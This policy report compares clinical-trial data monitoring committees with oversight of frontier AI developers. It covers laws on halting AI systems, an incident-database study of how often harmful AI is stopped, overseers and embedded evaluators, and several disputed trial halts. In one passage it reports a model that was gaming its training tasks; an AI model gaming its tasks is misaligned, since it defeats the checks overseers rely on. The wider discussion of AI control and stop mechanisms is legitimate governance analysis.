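Even these cover very different things. The Californian law requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. The Chinese rules mostly concern illegal content. Only the EU's Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law deal with stopping a system while it runs. In Korea the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, unless the company has good cause to refuse.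 Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government would work in a real emergency.

The figure of seven in forty slightly understates what the law covers. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and nine more are technical standards or company commitments, which we wouldn't expect to be binding. But the seven have serious gaps. None fully specifies how several companies should coordinate a halt, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may restart.

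These details matter more for AI than for a drug. When a sponsor ends a trial, doctors stop giving patients the drug. An AI agent can run on one company's servers, use a model hosted by another and act through a third's software. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt it, from the model down to the electricity supply, and an interruption at any of them leaves something running or unfinished. If the developer stops the model, for instance, other programs may still carry out instructions it has already issued. Cutting the power may destroy the logs investigators need. A charter for an AI overseer would therefore have to define a halt before specifying who can order one.

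Perez also studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents under fixed instructions, and Perez settled their disagreements using rules written beforehand. Excluding cases in which AI was incidental left 1,213. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, or 80%.

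| How the system was stopped | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Decision by a company or other private body | 76 |
| Order from a government agency | 58 |
| Court order | 41 |
| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| Automatic stop built into the system | 32 |

Perez judged that a stop would have been possible in 632 of the 972 incidents without one, but that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of them and technology in 126. In the other 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not.

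Perez's 80% figure depends on counting only interruptions that came while the harm was still going on. When a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez records no stop. Although a trial committee that halts a trial after 82 deaths cannot undo them, it protects the surviving patients. If halts that prevent further harm count, some of the 972 cases did end in one. Successful halts that drew little attention are also less likely to appear in a database of harms.

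The finding about missing authority is even less certain. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of cases, and Perez classed fake videos and similar content as a legal problem by convention, which raises the number of cases attributed to missing authority. The pattern reverses among systems that act with little supervision, where the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. The numbers are small, but they suggest that giving an overseer legal power over an autonomous agent will achieve little unless the developer has also built a reliable way to stop it.

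### Who oversees the developers

In late 2026, four kinds of body had some claim to oversee the leading AI developers. They differed most in what they could do when they found a problem.

| Overseer | Who appoints and funds it | What it sees | Can it halt? | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the company | The company's safety tests and procedures | Yes, it can block a release | The foundation's full board |
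| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust elects most of the board, and the company pays the directors | What managers report | The board can, but the trust can only change the board | Shareholders, by changing the trust's powers |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | Documents and models that it can demand from developers | Yes, through the Commission, within the EU market | The EU's courts |
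| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Commerce Department | Models that developers agree to share | No, it advises | The developer |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest formal power. When the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted the company's restructuring in October 2025, the terms allowed the committee to stop a release even if the model met OpenAI's own criteria. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but not on the company's. The other members sat on both, and the foundation received about a quarter of the company's shares. A clinical-trial charter would be very unlikely to let a major shareholder in the sponsor choose the monitoring committee from its own directors.

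The committee also depends on OpenAI's staff for its evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. In a clinical trial, the sponsor could not reorganise an outside reporting statistician's office partway through the trial. Two months after the reported disbanding, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The decision counts in OpenAI's favour, but it is evidence of the committee's independence only if the committee made it against the managers' wishes.

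The trustees of Anthropic's trust have no financial stake in the company, which satisfies the most important clause in a trial charter. But they cannot stop a training run directly. They would have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule the managers, and this would take much longer than the one day Pfizer took to end its torcetrapib trials. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

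Anthropic has halted its own work at least twice. In February 2026 it undid part of the training of a model, Mythos Preview, after finding that the model was gaming its tasks, and in April it froze a set of training environments. Perez notes that the company disclosed neither halt until August. Both halts seem sensible, but until then outsiders could not ask whether the company had acted soon enough.

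The EU AI Office is the only one of the four with both legal power and independence from the developers. It can demand documents and test models itself. The Commission, which it is part of, can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers concern the European market, so a developer could comply and keep training the same model. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but Perez points out that the Act gives no public authority the right to use it.

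The US government's testers depend on developers' goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing in August 2024, and Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined them by May 2026. An executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing. The government also has stronger powers not designed for AI, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic that month.

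### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers should slow down so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would accept a new kind of overseer, a team of outside evaluators with ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, though Google DeepMind's head had reservations about the details.

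Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Independent evaluators could see what the company had left out. Anthropic also says it cannot publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It wants the evaluators to see that information and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

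By October 15, a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started work with this access and had the right to publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Accenture had formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt its models, and the FDA advises trial committees to avoid continuing ties of this sort.

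OpenAI followed on November 16 by reaching agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the assessors chosen but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

Much depends on the terms under which evaluators work. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear procedure for escalating concerns. It says they should start with how the company monitors its own AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before OpenAI engaged Apollo, warns that embedded evaluation "may not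 amount to much" if the evaluators get too little access or their findings carry little weight in decisions.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) responds to Amodei's comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. It argues that bank supervision works because of three features that Anthropic's plan lacks. First, the bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it, since the money comes from the state or a levy on all banks. Second, the supervisor has a known series of steps to take, from a question to a warning to an order. Third, the supervisor has the power to act at the end of that series, for example by freezing a product. An evaluator with a desk in the building and the right to publish has none of these and is in effect an auditor, whose report arrives after the training run.

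Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay the evaluators from a fund to which all the developers contribute and which an independent body manages. A concern would go first to a named manager, then to the company's board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. A person who does not report to the chief executive could block a short list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
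- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment

They would also attach rules like those in a trial charter. The contract would state what evidence a halt requires and how long the halt lasts. An emergency halt would be short unless the independent body extended it, and the company could appeal quickly. Anyone who overrode the supervisor would have to record their name and reason. Supervisors would serve fixed terms and wait before taking a job with the developer, which would address the kind of consulting contract that caused trouble after VIGOR. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting such procedures.

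By their standard, however, a trial's monitoring committee is also just an auditor. The sponsor pays its members, and they can usually only make recommendations. Yet Pfizer followed its board's advice within hours. A sponsor that ignored such advice would still have to answer to the FDA, which decides whether the drug may be sold. Hospital ethics boards can also withdraw their approval. An evaluator inside a US AI company has much weaker backing, mainly publicity.

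Rosenbacke and colleagues are therefore right that something is missing, but giving the evaluators a veto isn't the only remedy. A law could require the company to send a regulator every serious warning, along with the company's written reply, and give the regulator the power to halt. A public body would then make a decision worth billions of dollars, instead of a small team of private evaluators. This would work even if the company paid the evaluators, although independent pay would still be better. The disadvantage is delay, because a regulator might need weeks to understand what the evaluators already know.

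A power to halt also achieves nothing if its holder is afraid to use it. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each developer to say whether anyone has ever used its halting procedure or tested it in front of independent observers. They would accept the answer "we have not yet stopped anything".

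They also admit that a contract is least reliable in the cases that matter most, because a developer facing an expensive halt could withdraw from it or move the work to another country. Amodei has since moved towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for a law on advanced AI: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control of the overall pace.

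## What does a committee say when it stops a trial, and what does it leave out?

A charter restricts what a monitoring committee may say as well as what it may do. The committee sometimes has to warn the sponsor, but any hint about the results can bias the rest of the trial. Committees have therefore developed ways to give advice without revealing the data behind it.

### Talking to the sponsor

Monitoring committees existed before open sessions did. DeMets, Fleming and Ellenberg (2021), in *Monitoring clinical trials in infectious diseases*, trace the open session to the AIDS trials that began in the mid-1980s, when one committee monitored many trials for two research networks. The committee had to keep the results secret but also needed to question the people running the trials, so its meetings had four parts. The members first looked at the unblinded data in a closed session. They then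 met the sponsors and investigators in an open session, withdrew to agree on their recommendations, and came back to announce them. Similar arrangements soon became standard in large trials.

Members ask better questions after seeing the data, but their questions are also more likely to reveal what the data show. If a member sees an excess of strokes and then asks how the hospitals diagnose strokes, the sponsor can infer that strokes are a concern.

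Written reports are also divided into open and closed parts. According to the FDA, the open part covers the same matters as the open session, with data from all treatment groups combined. The sponsor receives this part and can pass it on to investigators and ethics boards. The closed part compares the groups, and only the committee and its statistician see it. The open and closed sessions also have separate minutes.

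When a committee tells a sponsor that a trial should continue as designed, it always uses the same sentence, so the sponsor can't tell whether the committee is uneasy but not ready to act or has seen nothing worrying. If members added "we have no concerns" whenever they were calm, the sponsor would suspect a problem the first time they left it out. The message is therefore poor reassurance. Pfizer, for example, received it about a month before its torcetrapib trial ended.

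A sponsor needs more than a one-sentence recommendation to decide whether to stop a trial. The FDA suggests that the committee put its recommendation in writing and also explain it orally, so that the sponsor can ask questions. The committee still shares as little data as it can, because if the sponsor rejects the recommendation, the trial will continue under people who know some of the results. Some sponsors reduce this risk by choosing in advance a few people who will receive the recommendation and have the authority to act on it.

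A committee can also satisfy a regulator with less than the full results. In October 2020 the drug company Regeneron told the investigators of RECOVERY, a large COVID-19 trial, about a possible safety problem with an antibody treatment that both were testing. The committee for Regeneron's trial had advised the company to stop enrolling hospital patients who needed high-flow oxygen or ventilation. RECOVERY's investigators announced that they would keep enrolling and that their committee would review the data in six days. RECOVERY's committee recommended continuing, and its chair spoke confidentially with the chair of Regeneron's committee.

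The UK regulator still wanted the unblinded results. According to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*, the committee instead told the regulator which outcomes its members had reviewed. The committee also gave the numbers of patients and deaths, overall and among the patients of concern, with both treatment groups combined. The regulator accepted this. It knew how much evidence the committee had and that the members had reviewed the relevant data, but not which group was doing better.

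### When an action gives the result away

A committee can also reveal a concern by requesting data. Many sponsors supply data on side effects at every meeting but data on benefit only on request. Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* (2025) points out that the sponsor can infer a safety concern from such a request, because a committee with no worries about harm has little need to weigh it against benefit.

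A committee's request for benefit data can alert the sponsor to a possible safety concern, even if the sponsor sees no results. Suppose a committee has a safety concern at 10% of its reviews. It asks for benefit data at 60% of those reviews and, out of curiosity, at 5% of the others. In 1,000 reviews, it will make 60 requests because of a concern and 45 without one. A sponsor that receives a request can therefore raise its estimate of the probability of a concern from 10% to 57%.

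Cytel proposes that the sponsor solve this by providing benefit data at every meeting, whether or not anyone asks. The committee then doesn't have to request the data or wait for it. Cytel sells statistical services to sponsors and committees, so it has an interest in fuller reports, but its argument holds regardless.

Unscheduled meetings are harder to disguise. In *Data and Safety Monitoring Board Best Practices in Clinical Trials*, Klein, Morgan and colleagues (2026) advise committees to call one promptly when a safety concern, an unexpected side effect or an urgent sign of benefit emerges. A sponsor who learns that the committee will meet next week instead of in four months can guess that one of these has happened.

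Frequent scheduled meetings reduce the need for emergency ones. RECOVERY's committee met every two weeks at first and held 22 scheduled meetings in its first year. It held only two emergency meetings, both in response to requests from the regulator, so neither revealed anything about the interim data. Checking the data this often normally raises the risk of a false positive, but the committee intended to stop for benefit only if deaths fell by at least 3 to 3.5 standard errors. At that threshold, even twenty looks at the data would hardly have affected the error rate.

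A smaller trial could schedule short monthly calls between its main meetings. The members would have to hold every call, even when they had nothing to discuss, because a call held only when needed would reveal as much as an emergency meeting. Evaluators inside an AI company have a similar problem. If they ask for an agent's logs only when they suspect that agent, the request itself is a warning. The company would do better to send them every agent's logs automatically.

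### Who hears about a halt, and in what order

The committee normally tells only the sponsor, or a steering committee acting for it. The sponsor then decides and informs everyone else. In an American drug trial, the news typically spreads like this:

| Who is told | By whom | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The committee | The recommendation, the reason and the minimum data |
| FDA | The sponsor | The decision and, if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused serious unexpected harm, the supporting analysis |
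| Ethics boards | The sponsor or the investigators | The halt and any new risk to patients |
| Investigators | The sponsor | The halt, the risk and what to do with patients |
| Participants | Their study doctors | Which treatment they will get now, and what to watch for |
| Public | The sponsor | Whatever the sponsor chooses to publish, within the law |

The FDA wants sponsors to consult it before they end a trial, but a sponsor that learns of an immediate danger should protect patients first. Under US regulations, a sponsor that decides its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must stop the affected trials within five working days. It must also notify the agency, the ethics boards and all the investigators. A sponsor may have to report a suspected harm even if the trial continues, because the FDA accepts that a halt can require stronger evidence than a report.

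In practice, several of these steps may happen on the same day. Pfizer announced the end of its torcetrapib trial only hours after it began notifying hospitals, so the 15,000 patients almost certainly didn't all hear from their doctors first. Following the order more strictly would have been kinder to them, but every extra hour gives more people time to leak the news or trade on it.

### The ACCORD trial

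A sponsor can disclose death counts on the day it announces a halt, as the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) did in February 2008 with its ACCORD trial. ACCORD tested whether lowering blood sugar to nearly normal levels would prevent heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. NIH's *For Safety, NHLBI Changes Intensive Blood Sugar Treatment Strategy in Clinical Trial* (2008) reported 257 deaths among the 5,128 patients assigned to this intensive treatment and 203 among the 5,123 assigned to standard treatment, a difference of about 3 deaths a year for every 1,000 patients.

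The institute's director had accepted a recommendation from the trial's ten-member monitoring board to stop the intensive treatment 18 months early. The announcement said that patients receiving it would move to standard treatment and that doctors would continue to follow them. It also said that the researchers had not found the cause of the deaths, and that they had checked for a link to rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug already under suspicion, and found none. It warned patients elsewhere not to change their treatment without consulting a doctor, and said that few people at such high risk were being treated as intensively as those in the trial.

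Anyone could use these figures to check the decision. The z-score, calculated as for torcetrapib, is 54/√460, or about 2.5. That is high enough to justify a halt on safety grounds, but most committees would require a much higher score to claim a benefit early.

The announcement did not give the stopping boundary or the number of heart attacks and strokes, so for four months the public knew only about the harm. The first full results appeared in June and put the increase in the risk of death at 22%, according to NIH. The paper in the New England Journal of Medicine gave a p-value of 0.04, which is weaker evidence than the raw counts suggest. It also reported that 352 patients in the intensive group had suffered a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death, compared with 371 in the standard group. This small difference could easily be due to chance and would not have justified continuing.

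The institute could publish the death counts because the comparison was over and no longer needed protection. Two other parts of ACCORD, on blood pressure and blood fats, were continuing with the same patients, and the announcement gave no results for either.

Doctors wanted to know whether the same thing had happened in ADVANCE, a similar trial with 11,140 patients, but its results had not yet been published and only its monitoring committee knew. The trial's lead investigator asked the committee to make a public statement, and its chairman, Rory Collins, did so the following week. Collins said that the interim results "provide no confirmation" of the rise in deaths and that they were based on more than twice as much data as ACCORD's. The statement, reproduced in Healthcare in Europe's *Diabetes study does not confirm increased risk of death*, contained no death counts.

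This was an attestation, in which someone who had seen the closed evidence said publicly what it did or did not support. Speaking carried little risk, because the patients had made their final visits and the data were more than 99% complete. But the wording was ambiguous. "No confirmation" could mean that ADVANCE had ruled out an increase in deaths as large as ACCORD's, or only that it had not found one. The full results, published in June, showed that ADVANCE had ruled it out. There were 498 deaths with intensive treatment and 533 with standard treatment, and the confidence interval excluded an increase of more than about 6%. Collins could have told doctors much more in February by saying that the data ruled out a 20% increase.

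### AstraZeneca's pause

AstraZeneca said much less in September 2020, when it paused its trials of the COVID-19 vaccine it had developed with Oxford University after an unexplained illness in one participant. The company said that its "standard review process" had triggered a pause "to allow review of safety data" (McGregor, 2020, *Scientists see an upside to AstraZeneca halting its COVID-19 vaccine trial*).

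The next day its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, gave more details on a private call with investors. BioSpace's *AstraZeneca CEO Says COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Pause is the Second Since July* reports that he confirmed that a woman who had received the vaccine had transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. FDAnews' *AstraZeneca Says Cause of ‘Unexplained Illness’ in Phase 3 Vaccine Trial* reports that a company spokesperson disputed this, saying Soriot had told investors there was no final diagnosis yet. Soriot also described an earlier pause in July, after another participant developed neurological symptoms that doctors later attributed to multiple sclerosis. The company had never publicly disclosed that pause, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AstraZeneca CEO suggests vaccine trial’s suspension is its 2nd, elicits transparency concerns*.

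Two weeks later, Soriot defended the company by saying that it had to protect patients' privacy and "the integrity of the study" (Kahn, 2020, *Under fire, AstraZeneca CEO defends transparency of COVID-19 vaccine trials*). Both are good reasons to withhold a diagnosis, because the details of a single case can identify the patient, and revealing which injection she received partly unblinds the trial. But neither explains why the company didn't announce the July pause, which it could have done without describing anyone. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the call, in which investors had heard that the patient was a woman, what her symptoms were and that she would probably leave hospital soon.

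Soriot also said that pauses were very common and that the difference this time was that the world was watching, according to The Jerusalem Post. That attention was a reason to explain more, and the company could have said at once that this was the second pause, that an independent committee would review the case, and roughly how long such reviews take. The British trials resumed within days, but Time reports that the American one lost a month while US regulators reviewed the illness.

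DeMets and colleagues describe the confusion that followed a pause in a COVID-19 vaccine trial, which they do not name. People wondered about the "secret committee" behind the pause. They recommend articles in major media explaining what such committees do. That would help, but the public also needs basic facts about the specific case.

### The letter of March 2021

The next dispute was over how well the vaccine worked. On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its trial of 32,000 people in the United States, Chile and Peru had found the vaccine to be 79% effective, meaning that it reduced the risk of symptomatic COVID-19 by that much compared with placebo. The trial's monitoring board, eleven experts appointed by the US National Institutes of Health, knew of less favourable figures.

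*AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021), a Washington Post report republished by The Nation Thailand, describes what happened in private. The 79% efficacy figure came from data up to February 17. The board had called it "unstable" because outside experts had not yet decided whether many suspected infections counted as cases. With data up to March 16, efficacy was 75%. The board then advised releasing the data to the company and strongly recommended that it settle the 33 cases still in doubt, which could lower efficacy to 69%.

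A few doubtful cases can make this much difference because an effective vaccine leaves few infections in the vaccinated group. Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size, with 100 cases in the placebo group and 25 in the vaccinated group. The efficacy is then 75%, and six more cases in the vaccinated group would reduce it to 69%.

On Monday evening the board wrote to AstraZeneca and two US agencies that the company had published the figure that was "most favorable for the study as opposed to the most recent and most complete". Soon after midnight one of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, issued a public statement that the board was concerned AstraZeneca "may have included outdated information". The statement gave no numbers. One of the company's research leaders in Europe learned of it from a phone call at about five in the morning, according to BloombergQuint.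 The Washington Post then obtained the board's letter.

AstraZeneca published the fuller analysis on Thursday. Efficacy was 76%, which the company called consistent with its earlier, pre-specified analysis, according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from AstraZeneca announcing primary data*. The final figure was closer to the board's 75% than to the company's 79%, but slightly above the range the board had thought likely.

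### When may a committee break its silence?

Adrian Hill, one of the Oxford scientists behind the vaccine, called the board's behaviour "extraordinary". The statistician Stephen Evans thought such a public disagreement was unprecedented and suggested that the board might be going beyond its role, which was mainly to keep participants safe. He thought AstraZeneca might have been justified if the trial's plan had called for an analysis after a fixed number of cases, but that the board was right to object if the company had departed from the plan (quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NIAID statement on the DSMB expressing concern*).

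Committees also have practical reasons to stay silent. Sponsors might share less with a committee that could embarrass them, or choose more docile members next time. A public row could discourage people from taking a good vaccine. The FDA would also have checked all the data before authorising the vaccine, so the 79% could not have misled the American regulator for long.

On the other side, only the board and a few insiders knew the published figure was already out of date. Britain and much of Europe were using the vaccine, so people there were making decisions about it without waiting for the FDA. The US government had also issued its own press release based on the company's, which the institute's director, Anthony Fauci, gave as the reason for speaking out, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In LIGHT, the trial of the obesity drug Contrave, the committee had kept its promise of secrecy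 while a misleading figure circulated for ten weeks, which is a reason not to make silence a general rule.

Trialists disagree about exceptions to confidentiality. In a 2002 survey described by Borg Debono and colleagues, 10 of 20 trialists accepted that a committee could share interim data with outsiders when necessary, many of them specifically for safety. Four rejected this, and six had made no provision for it. A sponsor's misleading press release is a weaker reason for disclosure than danger to patients.

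The board was right to write its letter. The company had ignored a warning about this figure, and the trial already had enough data for its main analysis, so it no longer had much need for secrecy. The agency's statement is harder to defend. The agency could have first given AstraZeneca until the next afternoon to correct the figure. Because the statement contained no numbers, readers could not tell whether the true efficacy was 75% or 35%. Peter English, a retired specialist in disease control, called it "shamefully bad communication" that left room for damaging speculation. One extra sentence, saying that newer data put efficacy at between 69% and 75%, would have corrected the company's figure and shown that the vaccine still worked.

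A charter could prevent most such disputes by requiring the sponsor to show the committee any press release about the results a day or two before publication. If the sponsor published a figure the committee had objected to, the charter could allow the committee to publish a short correction giving the figure it considered right and the date of the data behind it.

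## Which trial halts were disputed, and why?

Three disputes, two from 2004 and one from 2020, were about halts, unlike the one over AstraZeneca's vaccine figures, which was about a press release. In each of the three, people outside the monitoring committee stopped a treatment, and critics asked what evidence they had and what right they had to act on it.

### ADAPT

The Alzheimer's Disease Anti-Inflammatory Prevention Trial (ADAPT) tested whether the painkillers naproxen and celecoxib could prevent Alzheimer's disease. The National Institute on Aging, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), sponsored the trial. From March 2001, it enrolled 2,528 people aged 70 or older who had no dementia but had a close relative with it.

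A monitoring committee compared the groups twice a year. It had four independent voting members and three non-voting members from inside the trial: an official of the institute, the director of the centre that handled the data, and an adviser on Alzheimer's disease (ADAPT Research Group, 2006, *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events*). The lead investigator, John Breitner, said in Cardiology Today's *Concerns about naproxen were probably overstated* (2005) that the committee voted in December 2004 to continue the trial without changes.

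A week later, on Friday, December 17, a cancer-prevention trial announced that it was stopping because of heart problems with celecoxib. Patients in that trial who took the dose ADAPT was using had 2.3 times the placebo group's rate of heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and cardiovascular deaths. The same day, the steering committee that ran ADAPT consulted the institute and the chair of the monitoring committee and suspended celecoxib. It also suspended naproxen.

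On Monday the NIH director's office reviewed ADAPT's preliminary figures on heart problems, sent them to the FDA and held a press conference. NIH's *Use of Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs Suspended in Large Alzheimer's Disease Prevention Trial* (2004) announced "an apparent increase" in cardiovascular events on naproxen but gave no numbers. According to Breitner, reporters pressed for a figure and then treated a preliminary estimate as definitive.

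By Tuesday the public had two explanations for the halt. In *NIH suspends study due to increased heart attacks, strokes* (2004), the Associated Press blamed naproxen, which Americans had used for 28 years and could buy without a prescription. In *Painkiller trial halted over heart fears*, Marris (2004) blamed patients' reactions to bad press. Breitner's account was closer to Marris's. He told Cardiology Today that the investigators had not suspended naproxen for "straightforward safety reasons" and had expected participants to stop taking their tablets.

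The investigators published the data on November 17, 2006, 23 months after the warning.

| Group | Participants followed up | Cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes | The same, plus heart failure and "mini-strokes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib | 717 | 17 | 28 |
| Naproxen | 713 | 23 | 40 |
| Placebo | 1,070 | 22 | 37 |

The placebo group was 1.5 times the size of each of the other groups, so the raw counts are misleading. At the placebo group's rate, about 15 people on naproxen would have had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease, but 23 did. The hazard ratio was 1.57 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 2.81), so the data were compatible with anything from a small benefit to almost three times the risk. The z-score was only about 1.5.

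On the broader outcome, the hazard ratio for naproxen was 1.63 (1.04 to 2.55), which is barely statistically significant. But the investigators had chosen these combinations of events after the halt and had no procedure for verifying the reported heart attacks and strokes. Celecoxib, the drug that had first raised concern, had a hazard ratio of 1.10 (0.67 to 1.79), well below the 2.3 in the cancer trial.

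Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who later led the LIGHT trial, attacked both the halt and the warning. In *ADAPT*, a commentary printed alongside the results, Nissen (2006) argued that NIH officials had bypassed the monitoring committee. He said that the news about celecoxib prompted them to look at ADAPT's data, and that they stopped the trial after seeing a marginal difference of the kind that repeated looks often produce by chance. In his view, an O'Brien-Fleming boundary would have prevented the halt. In a trial with five looks, that boundary requires a z-score of at least 2.28 at any look before the last. Nissen had told an FDA hearing that the warning was like yelling "fire" in a crowded auditorium. He also cited a review of observational studies that found no added risk with naproxen (relative risk 0.97).

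The investigators replied the next month in *The Suspension of Treatments in ADAPT* (Breitner, Martin and Meinert, 2006), insisting that the steering committee had made the decision. They agreed that the naproxen data alone would not have justified a halt. But continuing with naproxen would have required new consent forms and approval from seven ethics boards, and would have implied that naproxen was safe when celecoxib was not. On December 23, the FDA also suspended all prevention trials using celecoxib, so ADAPT would have had to stop for months anyway.

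They argued that stopping rules of the kind Nissen wanted mainly guard against false claims of benefit, and that stopping for harm requires less proof. They proposed a "mother test" of whether you would have advised your ageing mother to keep taking the drugs, and none of the trial's leaders could say yes. They did concede that the publicity had been "somewhat misleading". They blamed the long delay on scientific journals, five of which had rejected the paper, mostly because the results were not definitive.

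The dates support the investigators' account of who decided. They voted on Friday, and they say the NIH director's office did not review the figures until Monday. Breitner held a share in patents on using such painkillers to prevent Alzheimer's, which gave him a financial reason to continue the trial. He gave the share to charity the following month.

Nissen's wider complaint, that too many insiders could see the results, is better supported. NIH (2006) later confirmed that the steering committee had acted after a preliminary review of ADAPT's own data pointed to a possible risk with naproxen. One of the three investigators who signed the reply directed the data centre and sat on the monitoring committee. Outsiders could not tell how much the unblinded results had influenced a decision that the investigators described as mostly practical.

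The principle that harm needs less proof supports the halt much better than it supports the warning. ADAPT's volunteers were healthy, and the drug offered them only a possible benefit years later. Most people who took naproxen outside the trial were in pain, and it helped them. A warning based on eight extra events could harm them too, since some would presumably be frightened into switching to a painkiller with a worse record. The steering committee had suspended naproxen partly to avoid implying that it was safer than celecoxib, but the public concluded that it was dangerous.

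Journals' reluctance does not fully excuse the delay. The NIH could have put the counts in its press release, as one of its institutes did when it stopped part of ACCORD in 2008. Anyone could then have seen how weak the evidence was. The halt itself looks better in hindsight, because naproxen turned out not to prevent Alzheimer's. Alzforum's *Closing the Book on NSAIDs for Alzheimer's Prevention* reports that in a later trial led by Breitner, two years of naproxen caused significant side effects and brought no benefit.

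### Hydroxychloroquine

The FDA authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, against COVID-19 in March 2020, before any large randomised trial had tested it. By May two such trials were under way. The World Health Organization's (WHO) Solidarity trial had enrolled nearly 3,500 patients in 17 countries, and Britain's RECOVERY trial had enrolled more than 10,000. Both trials divided patients among several treatments.

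On May 22 the Lancet published a non-randomised study of 96,032 hospital patients on six continents, based on data from a company called Surgisphere. It compared patients whose doctors had prescribed hydroxychloroquine or a related drug with patients whose doctors had not. After adjustment for known differences between the groups, the death rate was about 34% higher with hydroxychloroquine (hazard ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.22 to 1.46).

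Solidarity's executive group, which represented ten of the participating countries, met the next day and stopped enrolling patients in the hydroxychloroquine part of the trial. WHO announced this two days later at a briefing, transcribed in Rev's *World Health Organization (WHO) Coronavirus Press Conference May 25* (2020). WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said that the group had wanted to err on the side of caution and that the trial's investigators had been asking questions about the study. Another official, Michael Ryan, acknowledged that neither WHO nor the steering committee could see the trial's results. The pause would last until the monitoring committee had reviewed them.

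In Britain, the medicines regulator wrote to RECOVERY's investigators that recruitment to hydroxychloroquine should stop immediately. RECOVERY's monitoring committee already had some concerns. On May 13, with 1,387 patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine and 2,813 to usual care, it had seen slightly more deaths on the drug, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The charter had no numerical stopping rule. Under it, the committee had to judge whether the evidence on deaths was strong enough to change treatment nationally and globally, and it thought the evidence was not.

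After the regulator's letter, the full committee again reviewed all the data available by 12:22 on May 23. The next day, its chairman stated in *RECOVERY trial DMC Chairman's report* (Sandercock, 2020) that the committee saw "no cogent reason to suspend recruitment for safety reasons", and that RECOVERY's hazard ratio differed significantly from the Lancet's 1.335 (p = 0.01). The regulator did not get the unblinded data on deaths it had asked for, but agreed that day that the trial could continue.

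The chairman's letter revealed more than the committee probably intended. A p-value of 0.01 means that the two hazard ratios, on the logarithmic scale, were about 2.58 standard errors apart. The Lancet's confidence interval implies a standard error of 0.046 for its estimate. A reader who guessed 0.064 for RECOVERY's, which is what the trial's published result later implied, could have calculated the secret figure:

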